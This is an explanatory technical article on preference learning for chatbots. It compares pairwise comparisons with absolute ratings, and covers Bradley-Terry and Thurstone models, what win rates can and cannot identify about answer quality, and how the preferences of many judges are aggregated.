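# Uncertainty about comparisons and uncertainty about absolute quality in preference learning

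## Comparisons, ratings and the kinds of uncertainty in them

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that works from judgements about which outputs are better, and developers use it to shape how chatbots such as ChatGPT answer. The judge may be a person or another AI model. In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In an absolute rating, the judge gives one answer a score on a fixed scale, such as 4 out of 5. Developers use both kinds of verdict to train new systems and rank finished ones. A judge can be certain that one answer is better than another and have little idea whether either is good, so the two kinds of verdict can't simply be treated as measures of the same quantity.

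Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and three answers to it:

- A: "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight much more than the red part, so blue light reaches your eyes from every direction."
- B: "It has to do with how sunlight behaves in the air."
- C: "The sky reflects the colour of the sea."

Suppose a hundred annotators compare answers A, B and C in pairs. Ninety choose A over B, 73 choose B over C, and 96 choose A over C. Another annotator then rates each answer alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a scale for such ratings: 5 means excellent, 4 good, 3 acceptable but nothing special, 2 incomplete or confusing, and 1 wrong or unhelpful. On that scale, the annotator gives A a 4, B a 3 and C a 1.

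Answer B easily beats answer C but still has little substance. More generally, Lambert notes that the answer annotators choose is often just better than the alternatives shown, rather than correct in any global sense, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

Models of comparisons and ratings both start from utility, an unobserved number that represents how good a judge finds an answer. Researchers can observe how often judges choose one answer over another. With enough comparisons, this frequency approaches the win probability, the chance that one answer is chosen over the other.

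The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

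Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A has a score of 2.2 and B has a score of 0, the odds on A are about 9 to 1, because $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, and A's win probability is 0.90. A gap of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73, so if B beats C with that probability, C's score is −1. The gap between A and C must then be 3.2, which gives A a win probability of 0.96 against C. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten to all three scores would not change any prediction.

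A reward model, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, is a neural network that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number. Developers usually make one by fitting a language model with a small extra output layer. They then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To train the reward model itself on comparisons, they minimise the loss

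$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

averaged over all the pairs in the data. With A ahead of B by 2.2, each annotator who chose A contributes a loss of 0.105 and each who chose B contributes 2.305. Over the ninety and the ten, the average is 0.325. A gap of 1 would give 0.413 and a gap of 4 would give 0.418, so training settles near 2.2, where the predicted win probability matches the observed share. The gap therefore records how often annotators side with A, which need not be how much better they think A is. If all hundred found A very slightly better and said so every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, without limit.

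OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained on every pair in each ranking, up to 36. It treated the difference between two answers' scores as the log odds that an annotator would prefer the first answer. Because the comparisons did not determine a zero point, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged 0.

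The idea of inferring a scale from comparisons is older than Bradley and Terry. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always give the same verdict. The impression that a sample makes must fluctuate, then. Thurstone let the impressions of each sample follow a normal distribution around a typical value, its place on the scale, and on each occasion the sample that makes the better impression wins. The law reads

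$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B},$$

where $S$ is the scale value, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the spreads of the two sets of impressions, ρ is the correlation between them, and $x_{AB}$ is the observed share of wins converted into standard deviations. In the simplest case the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero. Ninety wins in a hundred then put A 1.81 spreads above B. Chaining A to B and B to C predicts that A beats C with probability 0.97, where Bradley-Terry gives 0.96. For data like these the choice of curve hardly matters, and researchers still use the normal one: *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates annotators by adding normal noise to the difference between two scores.

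Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood sees both samples as a little better than usual. This raises the correlation between the two errors, which largely cancel when the judge compares the samples, but a rating of one sample alone includes the full effect of the mood. Contrast lowers the correlation, since a very fine sample can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone.

### Two models of ratings

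The simplest model treats a rating as the utility plus some error. Developers can then train a reward model by regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and the rating. This assumes that every step on the scale represents the same difference in utility. Under that assumption, A's one-point lead over B is half of B's two-point lead over C, but the comparisons imply that the gap between A and B is larger.

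An ordered-threshold model removes that conflict. It divides the line of perceived quality into bands, and the rating is the band into which the judge's impression falls. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the standard form, in which

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s),$$

with $s$ the score of the answer and $\zeta_k$ the upper edge of band $k$. Statisticians call this the ordered logit model, or ordered probit when a normal curve replaces the logistic one. The bands need not be equally wide. Let a rating of 1 cover everything below −0.8, a 2 the narrow strip up to −0.4, a 3 the stretch up to 1.2, a 4 the stretch up to 3.5, and a 5 the rest. Scores of 2.2, 0 and −1 then fall in the bands for 4, 3 and 1, just as the annotator rated the answers. Noise means that A will not always get its 4. The chance of a 3 or lower is σ(1.2 − 2.2),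 or 0.27, and the chance of a 4 or lower is σ(3.5 − 2.2), or 0.79. That leaves 0.52 for a 4 and 0.21 for a 5.

The edges of the bands make a rating absolute because they tie the score to words such as "good" and "acceptable". But they also make ratings of borderline answers unreliable. An answer exactly on the edge at 1.2 gets a 3 or lower half the time and a 4 or higher the other half. *SoliReward* (2025), which deals with reward models for generated video, attributes the poor agreement in one round of an earlier rating project to such borderline cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell below 0.1 in that round. Real differences of taste would also lower kappa, so the figure alone does not settle the cause. *SoliReward* also notes a similar problem with comparisons. An annotator who must choose between two nearly equal videos breaks the tie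 somehow, and the choice is recorded as a preference.

Many projects collect comparisons with a strength attached, which fall between plain comparisons and ratings. An annotator marks A as "significantly better" or "slightly better" than B, often as an integer from 1 to 5, so the verdict looks just like a rating in a data file. For Llama 2, Meta required a larger score gap for stronger preferences and set the margins by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead apply the threshold model to the gap between two scores and learn the edges between strength levels from the data. On comparisons held back from training, their models predicted the strength to within one level about 85% of the time. These strengths are still relative, since A can be significantly better than B when A is excellent and B is passable, or when A is passable and B is terrible.

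### Three sources of uncertainty

At least three different situations can produce a win probability of 0.5 in a comparison between A and B.

A reward model that has seen no questions about light may give the two answers equal scores because it has learned nothing that separates them. Its predicted preference probability of 0.5 then reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and which more relevant data would reduce. A few hundred comparisons might move the probability to 0.9.

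Or every annotator may find the choice close and pick A one day and B the next. This variation in one judge's verdicts on the same item is called judgement noise. More comparisons would make the estimate of the 0.5 preference rate more precise but wouldn't change the rate itself.

A preference rate of 0.5 can also come from disagreement, meaning stable differences between judges about the same item. For example, half the annotators may have small children, want something short, and choose B every time, while the other half choose A every time. Each annotator is certain, so the 0.5 describes the make-up of the panel and not any individual member.

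Thurstone saw where the second case begins to overlap with the third. The law originally applied to one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone thought it was safe to extend it to a group in which each person judges once, provided the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the samples. To find out whether it is split, a researcher has to have the same people judge the same pair more than once. With only one verdict per pair, the researcher cannot separate noise from disagreement, however many pairs the dataset holds.

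Agreement rates do not distinguish between the kinds of uncertainty in comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Annotators would agree at about this rate if every pair had a favourite that each of them picked with probability 0.84. They would also do so if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%. The even division could come from individual annotators wavering or from two groups with fixed, opposing preferences.

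The research literature often groups these kinds of uncertainty together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the case where different users want different things separately, but its category of "label noise" covers both annotators who make mistakes and annotators who disagree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If the last two figures were error rates, the labels would be barely useful. Some of the labels counted as noisy may come from people with different tastes who answered correctly for themselves, in which case a method that filters out or corrects "noise" would remove the views of a minority.

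*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which helped to establish the field, handled judgement noise and epistemic uncertainty separately. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. To account for judgement noise, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps every win probability at 0.95 and would lower the running example's 0.90 to 0.86. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained several reward models on different samples of the data, then asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions diverged. In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random. Annotators could also declare two clips equally good, and the loss counted this as half a vote for each, so training treated a confident judgement of equality as a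 50% chance of preferring either clip. Models that give ties a probability of their own avoid this.

A win probability and the uncertainty about that probability are separate quantities. If A wins nine of ten comparisons or 900 of a thousand, the estimated win probability is 0.90 either way, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98 in the first case and from 0.88 to 0.92 in the second. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own epistemic uncertainty, applies this distinction to scores. Each answer's score has a lower and an upper bound, and the smallest and largest possible gaps between the two scores determine the bounds on the win probability. If A's score is 2.2 and B's is 0, each give or take 0.5, the gap lies between 1.2 and 3.2 and the win probability between 0.77 and 0.96. Two answers with equal scores have an estimated win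 probability of 0.5 whatever the bounds. If each score is bounded within 0.1 either side, the win probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so the answers are close to evenly matched. If the bounds are 1.5 either side, the range is 0.05 to 0.95, and the scores give almost no information about which answer is better.

### Why comparisons became the standard

Ratings carry information about absolute quality, but developers mostly train on comparisons, mainly because of a belief that people give comparisons more consistently. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because, in their experience with their own tasks, it was "much easier" for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their experiment on the two kinds of data used a program that knew the true reward in place of human judges, so it tested which kind is easier to learn from. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons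 worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, neither was consistently better.

Later work treats this belief as a premise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) opens by remarking that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score, then moves on to the mathematics. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces the verdicts to "chosen" and "rejected", trains with the Bradley-Terry loss and keeps ratings separately. Some datasets start as ratings and still end up in that form. In UltraFeedback, a large set of AI judgements, answers were scored first, and developers then paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring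 one picked at random. On the sky question, that would keep the fact that A beat C but drop the scores of 4 and 1.

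## Mathematical results for a single judge: what win rates and ratings determine

Developers who train on comparisons and drop the ratings lose information that no number of further comparisons can restore. Suppose a single judge gave all the verdicts on the sky question, so that none of the variation comes from disagreement between judges. Suppose also that the judge compared the same pairs on so many separate occasions that the win probabilities are exact: 0.90 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.96 for A over C. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The comparisons identify the win probabilities but leave the utilities behind them mostly unidentified.

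### Level, unit and spread

Under the Bradley-Terry model, A has a 0.90 probability of beating B whether their scores are 9.2 and 7.0 or 2.2 and 0, so both answers could be superb or dreadful. Judges compare only answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing any win probability. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores by a single constant so that answers written by its annotators averaged 0, but this left open how the levels of different prompts compare.

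Win rates also leave the unit of the scale undetermined. In Thurstone's model, the win probability depends on the gap between two answers divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the judge's impressions of them. If the impressions are independent, a gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives 1/√2, or 0.71, and a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2 gives 2/√8, also 0.71. The better answer wins 76% of the time in both cases, so win rates can't distinguish a judge who sees a small difference clearly from one who sees a large difference through a lot of noise. The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity. Its full formula is $\sigma((r_A - r_B)/\tau)$, where τ is the amount of judgement noise, but the usual version sets τ to 1. A's lead of 2.2 over B is therefore a lead of 2.2 units of noise.

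Thurstone also let each answer have a spread of its own, and one would expect answers to differ in this respect. The vague answer B might strike the judge as adequate one day and empty the next, while A makes much the same impression every time. Comparisons cannot show it. Write $v$ for the variance of an answer's impressions (the square of the standard deviation) and $c$ for the covariance between two answers. The win probability depends on these only through the variance of the difference, $v_A + v_B - 2c_{AB}$. Now pick any number $d$ for each answer and add $d_i + d_j$ to the covariance of every pair $i$ and $j$, which means adding $2d_i$ to the variance of answer $i$. The variance of the difference becomes

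$$(v_A + 2d_A) + (v_B + 2d_B) - 2(c_{AB} + d_A + d_B) = v_A + v_B - 2c_{AB},$$

and every win probability stays where it was. For instance, start with three independent answers that all have a variance of 1, and set $d$ to 1 for B and 0 for the others. B's variance triples, its covariance with A and with C rises from 0 to 1, and the variance of every difference is still 2.

Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, showed that changes of this kind, together with a change of unit, generate every Thurstone model that fits the same comparisons equally well. This holds even when a researcher sees each judge's verdicts on all the pairs together, which is more information than win rates alone. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*,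 show that with $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least 3, a researcher has to add $n + 2$ assumptions from outside the data. One sets the level, one sets the unit and the other $n$ deal with the variances and covariances. An earlier thesis, Tsai (2001), *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms*, attributes the problem to the discreteness of the data and their "difference structure". This fits the algebra, since the unit is lost because a verdict of "A" does not record by how much A won, and the rest is lost because the verdict depends only on a difference.

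Independence is the usual way out. If all the covariances are zero, then adding $d_i + d_j$ keeps them at zero only when $d_A = -d_B$, $d_A = -d_C$ and $d_B = -d_C$, and the only numbers that satisfy all three are zeros. With enough answers in play, the comparisons then do determine which answers make the steadier impression. But the comparisons cannot vouch for the assumption. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, fitted Thurstone's simplest model, with independent utilities of equal variance, to the rankings that 57 Spanish psychology students gave of four career areas. It fitted well. By Tsai's rule, so does a model in which the utilities are correlated and the variances run from 1.6 to 3.2. Their other dataset came out differently. When 294 students compared seven small cars in all 21 pairs, no model with independent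 utilities fitted. Comparisons can refute independence, then, and never confirm it. (In these data the variation runs across students and not across one judge's occasions, but the algebra is the same.)

The same choices can be compatible with a negative correlation between two preferences and with an almost perfect positive one. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández analysed the choices of 96 women students, who said which of two celebrities they would rather spend an hour talking to. The researchers expected students keen on Hillary Clinton to be cool towards Nancy Reagan, so from the equally good solutions they picked the one with the most negative correlation between the two, −0.51. Their formula for moving between solutions replaces a correlation ρ with $k\rho + 1 - k$. As $k$ shrinks towards 0, the correlation rises towards 1 and the fit stays the same.

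For answers to one prompt, independence is hard to believe anyway, given the shared effect of mood that Thurstone described.

### A precise gap between two vague scores

With a limited number of comparisons, the scores also carry epistemic uncertainty, which behaves oddly because the level is missing. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) is about essay marking in which teachers compare two pieces of work instead of giving marks. In its Bayesian version of the model, each essay has a probability distribution over scores, which starts wide (the prior) and narrows as teachers make more comparisons.

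Apply the same idea to A and B. Let each score start with a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 7.07, independent of the other. Verdicts bear on the difference between the scores and never on their sum. For two independent normal quantities with the same spread, the sum and the difference are independent of each other, so whatever the verdicts teach about the difference leaves the sum exactly as uncertain as before. After about 220 comparisons, with A winning 90% of them, the standard deviation of each score has fallen to 5, and it will fall no further. The correlation between the scores has risen from 0 to 0.999. The standard deviation of the difference is then

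$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2 - 2 \times 0.999 \times 5 \times 5} = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22.$$

A's lead is 2.2 ± 0.44 at the 95% level, so its win probability lies between 0.85 and 0.93. The expected sum of the scores is still 0, so the individual scores are 1.1 and −1.1, each ± 10, and anyone who read them separately would conclude that either answer could easily win. RewardUQ's separate bounds on the two scores would put A's lead between −17.8 and 22.2. Separate bounds suit errors that are unrelated or opposed, but when two answers share an error, they discard nearly all the information from the comparisons.

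The remaining standard deviation of 5 is also epistemic uncertainty, but reducing it requires data other than comparisons. A Bayesian fit can hide this limitation. With a hundred answers instead of two, and the same prior on each, unlimited comparisons would leave each score with a standard deviation of only 0.71. The extra precision about the level comes entirely from the prior, which treats the scores as scattered independently around a known average of 0, so the average of a hundred of them must lie close to 0. If a weak chatbot wrote all hundred answers, that assumption is false, and the model will give every answer too high a score and too small a standard deviation.

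### When the frequent winner has the lower average

In Thurstone's model, the answer that wins more often always has the higher average utility. This follows from the normal curve and can fail with other kinds of noise. Suppose answer D is always worth exactly 1 to the judge. Answer E opens with a joke that falls flat on 60% of occasions, when the answer is worth 0, and delights the judge on the other 40%, when it is worth 5. D wins 60% of the comparisons, yet E's average utility is 2 and D's is 1. A developer who wants to serve the judge as well as possible over many occasions should prefer E, but D would still win most comparisons even if their number were unlimited.

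Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state the general result in *Time Will Tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the distribution of the noise. It is enough to assume that the noise is symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to push the difference between two answers up by a given amount as down by that amount. An answer that wins more than half the time then has the higher average. The noise in the joke example is not symmetric, because E loses by 1 and wins by 4.

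Their alternative to such an assumption is to time the judge, since people tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. If that holds here, a judge reaches the verdicts for E, won by a margin of 4, sooner than the verdicts for D, won by a margin of 1. Choices then reveal a preference for D if, by every possible deadline, the judge has reached at least as many verdicts for D as for E. Each deadline corresponds to some size of margin, so the condition means that, for every margin, D wins by that much or more at least as often as E does. D's average then cannot be lower. In the example, D leads 60 to 40 in the end, but E leads 40 to 0 at an early deadline, so the condition fails. This is the correct result, because D's average is lower than E's.

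If the condition fails, the researcher learns only that the win rate has not settled the question. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, under the stronger assumption of symmetric noise, researchers can use response times to infer preferences between options that the judge never compared. If the noise is also "Fechnerian", meaning that the win probability depends only on the utility gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model, researchers can also predict win probabilities for new pairs.

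These results depend on the link between response speed and preference strength, which is unreliable in annotation work. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that some annotators are faster than others and some tasks take longer to read. Their training method therefore uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. With simulated judges, it matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry method using 61% to 83% of the data. The simulations had the link between speed and strength built in, so they test whether the method can exploit that link, not how strong it is among real annotators.

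### Trade-offs across prompts

Developers mostly choose between versions of a chatbot, each of which answers thousands of prompts, and a version that does better on some prompts may do worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that ordinal comparisons cannot, in general, determine which version is better.

The proof uses two versions of a chatbot, Plain and Careful, that differ on only two prompts. Plain gives the better answer to the sky question, and Careful gives the better answer to a question about a medicine's dose. A school and a hospital each want to pick a version. They agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but the school cares more about the sky question and prefers Plain overall, while the hospital cares more about the dose and prefers Careful. Because they agree on each prompt, their annotators produce identical comparisons.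 A training procedure given only the comparisons and the available versions must therefore select the same version for both, which will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons do not help, because the two datasets remain identical at any size.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and the other model makes an improvement worth 0.2 on each of the other two. The second model has more wins, two to one.

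The theorem concerns plain verdicts, but win rates don't determine the size of an improvement either. A defender of the Bradley-Terry model might object that larger improvements ought to win more often, and Whitfill and Slocum answer with two examples. An answer that differs from its rival only in lacking an obvious spelling mistake will win nearly every time, and so will sound medical advice against dangerous advice, though much more is at stake in the second case. The earlier point about units makes their argument more general. If the amount of noise can differ from prompt to prompt, a small gap on a clear question and a large gap on a confusing one can have equal win rates, so the school and the hospital could produce identical win rates as well as identical verdicts. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out only by setting τ to 1 on every prompt. Most preference datasets also have only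 one verdict per pair, which isn't enough to determine a win rate, so the reward model has to estimate it from other pairs that look similar.

The theorem's importance depends on how often real training forces a trade-off between prompts. If some version of the chatbot could give both the better answer about the sky and the better answer about the dose, it would suit both the school and the hospital, and knowing the order of the answers would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Of the 100 pairs held back from training, 27 had a higher loss at the end than at the start, though the average loss fell, so some trading between prompts evidently occurs. But a higher loss on a pair only means that the chatbot favours the preferred answer less strongly than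 it did, and its answer to that prompt may be no worse.

None of this requires a level. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two sets of scores $r$ and $r'$ rank all possible versions of a chatbot identically exactly when

$$r'(x, y) = a\,r(x, y) + b(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $a$ a positive number common to all prompts and $b(x)$ a constant that may differ for each. Every version has to answer every prompt, so $b(x)$ adds the same amount to the total of each and cancels. The common $a$ is what trade-offs need: a gap of 1 has to mean the same on the sky question as on the dose. Whitfill and Slocum accordingly asked annotators how much money an improvement would be worth to them, which supplies a common unit and still no level.

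The sizes of the gaps between scores can matter on a single prompt too, when the outcome is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system that must choose between a reliably mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. On the sky question, suppose a chatbot can either give B or attempt an answer that will turn out like A with some probability and like C otherwise. If the Bradley-Terry scores of 2.2, 0 and −1 for A, B and C are true utilities, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of A exceeds 1/3.2, or 31%. That threshold would be the same if all the scores were ten points higher or twice as large, but it depends on the ratio of the A–B gap to the B–C gap. The estimate of that ratio relies on the assumption that the judge is equally noisy on every pair.

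Comparisons work well for picking the best of several finished answers to one prompt, because that choice requires neither the level nor the unit. The developer needs the level when there is another option, such as declining to answer, passing the question to a person or spending more computing time on another draft. Whether to send B or try again depends on whether B is good enough, and B's win over C doesn't show that.

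### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the model is false

The Bradley-Terry model gets the sizes of the gaps between scores from an assumption, so it matters whether the assumption holds and what the scores mean if it doesn't. An easy check for three answers is to multiply the odds. The odds on A against B are 9 to 1 and the odds on B against C are 2.7 to 1, so the odds on A against C should be about 24 to 1, which matches A's win probability of 0.96 against C. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, the model holds exactly when the odds for every pair are the ratio of the two answers' strengths.

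They also connect this condition with how developers collect data. If the winners and losers come independently from two separate pools, the model holds. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Some developers build their pairs this way, taking the "chosen" answers from a strong chatbot and the "rejected" ones from a weak chatbot. A score of 2.2 then means that the strong chatbot produces the answer about nine times as often as the weak one. This may go along with quality, but the score measures only how often each chatbot produces the answer, and no judge has compared the answers. If developers write the winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent and the model may well be false.

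When it is false, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss is smallest when the fitted win probabilities are as close as possible to the judge's true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the scores depend on which pairs the developer collected as well as on the judge.

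Changing one win rate in the running example shows how much difference this can make. A still beats B 90% of the time and B still beats C 73% of the time, but A now beats C only 60% of the time. The preferences contain no cycle, but the odds no longer multiply. The table gives the win probabilities that a Bradley-Terry fit would converge to with unlimited data, first when all three pairs are equally common and then when A and C are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs.

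| Pair | Judge's win probability | Fit, pairs equally common | Fit, A–C ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

With equal numbers of each pair, A, B and C get scores of 0.98, 0 and −0.23. With the lopsided data they get 0.61, 0 and 0.09, so C ranks above B, although the judge prefers B to C nearly three times out of four. Both columns use the same judge and differ only in how often each pair was compared.

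Collecting more data of the same kind will not fix this. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered an artificial judge's win probabilities so that they no longer fit the model but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training found those scores about as accurately as it did for a judge whose probabilities fit the model. But the predicted win probabilities were off by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.028 for the judge that fit the model. A developer who looked only at how well the scores had settled would miss this error. Comparing predicted and observed win rates would reveal it, but that requires repeated verdicts on the same pairs.

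### Ratings under the same test

Ratings avoid some of these difficulties, but their numerical values are arbitrary. The marks from 1 to 5 label ordered categories, and other numbers in the same order would serve equally well. Whitfill and Slocum object to rating scales for this reason, noting that an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1 out of 5. Changing the numbers can distort the gap between two answers' average ratings, and can even reverse which answer is ahead. Suppose the judge rates each of two answers twice, giving the first 3 and 3 and the second 1 and 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If the top two categories are renumbered from 4 and 5 to 9 and 10, the categories stay in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, which puts the second answer ahead.

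The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this argument against research on happiness in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Surveys ask people to choose between categories such as "very happy" and "not too happy", and researchers then compare the averages of groups. Bond and Lang show that if happiness follows a normal curve in each group and the spreads differ, some stretching of the scale always reverses the order of the averages. Suppose one group has an average of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Replacing each person's happiness $h$ with $e^{h}$ keeps everybody in the same order but changes the averages to about 15 and 90.

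Some conclusions hold under any labels that keep the marks in order. If one answer receives each mark or better at least as often as another does, its average is at least as high. In the threshold model set out earlier, A gets a 4 or better 73% of the time and B 23%, and A leads at every other mark too, so A's average is higher than B's under all such labels. But whether A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C depends on the labels, or on a model that replaces them.

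The threshold model is such a replacement, and it also has a free constant. Adding ten to every answer's score and every band edge leaves the chance of each rating unchanged. Ratings therefore determine an answer's score only relative to the band edges. That is still what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to send the answer. These relative scores can be compared across prompts if the judge keeps the edges in the same place.

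Ratings can also determine the spread of an answer's impressions, which comparisons do not. For example, in the normal version of the threshold model, two answers might have the same typical score of 1, but one is steady, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other erratic, with a standard deviation of 3. With the bands used earlier, impressions below −0.4 get a 2 or lower and impressions above 3.5 get a 5. The steady answer gets a 2 or lower 8% of the time and a 5 less than 1% of the time, compared with 32% and 20% for the erratic answer. Under a normal curve, these shares put the two edges 3.9 standard deviations apart for the steady answer and 1.3 apart for the erratic one. The edges are the same for both answers, so the erratic answer must have three times the spread. This method needs at least two edges, so it works with a three-category scale but not with a thumbs up or down. It also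 assumes that impressions are normally distributed.

### Fixing the zero point

Psychologists looked for ways to give comparisons a zero point long before reward models existed. *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons* (Shuford, Jones and Bock, 1960) measured the utility of four birthday gifts, relative to receiving nothing, by having people choose between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between a pen for certain and an even chance of a watch or nothing, the pen is worth half as much as the watch on a scale where receiving nothing is 0. An earlier experiment had used choices between single gifts and pairs of gifts for the same purpose. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to include "no answer" among the options that judges compare. Each prompt would then have its own zero, because going without an answer is worse for some questions than for others.

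Market researchers have faced the same problem with MaxDiff, a survey method that scales items by preference or importance. Orme (2009), in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, used extra calibration questions to get an absolute scale.

Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, writes that comparative judgements have clear advantages over ratings, but that judging one item more positively than another "does not allow any conclusions" about whether either is attractive. He presents three methods that may locate the origin of the scale by comparing nested models, where one model is a restricted version of the other.

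The sky question shows how ratings and comparisons could fit together in such an approach. The comparisons put A 2.2 above B and 3.2 above C. Suppose the judge then rates only A, many times. A gets a 2 or lower 7% of the time, which in the threshold model puts it 2.6 above the bottom edge of "acceptable". B must then be 0.4 above that edge and C 0.6 below it, so the ratings of A show that B is acceptable and C is not.

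The calculation assumes that a unit of score means the same in ratings as in comparisons. The researcher can test this by having the judge rate B as well. A gets a 3 or lower 27% of the time and B 77% of the time, so the log odds differ by 2.2, as they did in the comparisons. If the difference were 1.1, the ratings would be twice as noisy as the comparisons, and a single conversion factor would correct for that. With ratings of C too, the researcher can check the whole construction by fitting two models, a restricted one in which the same utilities underlie both the comparisons and the ratings, and a freer one in which each has its own. If the freer model fits clearly better, the judge applies different standards when comparing answers and when rating them, and a zero point found from the ratings can't simply carry over to the comparisons.

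## Mathematical results for many judges: averages, majorities and cycles

Even if a chatbot's developers knew one judge's utilities exactly, they would still have to combine what the chatbot's many users want into one score per answer. Comparisons and ratings combine people's wishes in different ways and can favour opposite answers.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. For example, if 80% of customers are well off and lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10,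 mentioning it raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But customers vote against mentioning it by 80 to 20, and a Bradley-Terry model fit to these votes scores the answer without the grant higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

None of these customers is careless or unsure, so the problem comes from disagreement alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything, such as income, that affects a judge's verdict but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes a judge's passing mood, so their results cover judgement noise as well as disagreement. The joke answer E had the higher average but lost most comparisons for the same mathematical reason, except that the judgements varied between occasions rather than between customers.

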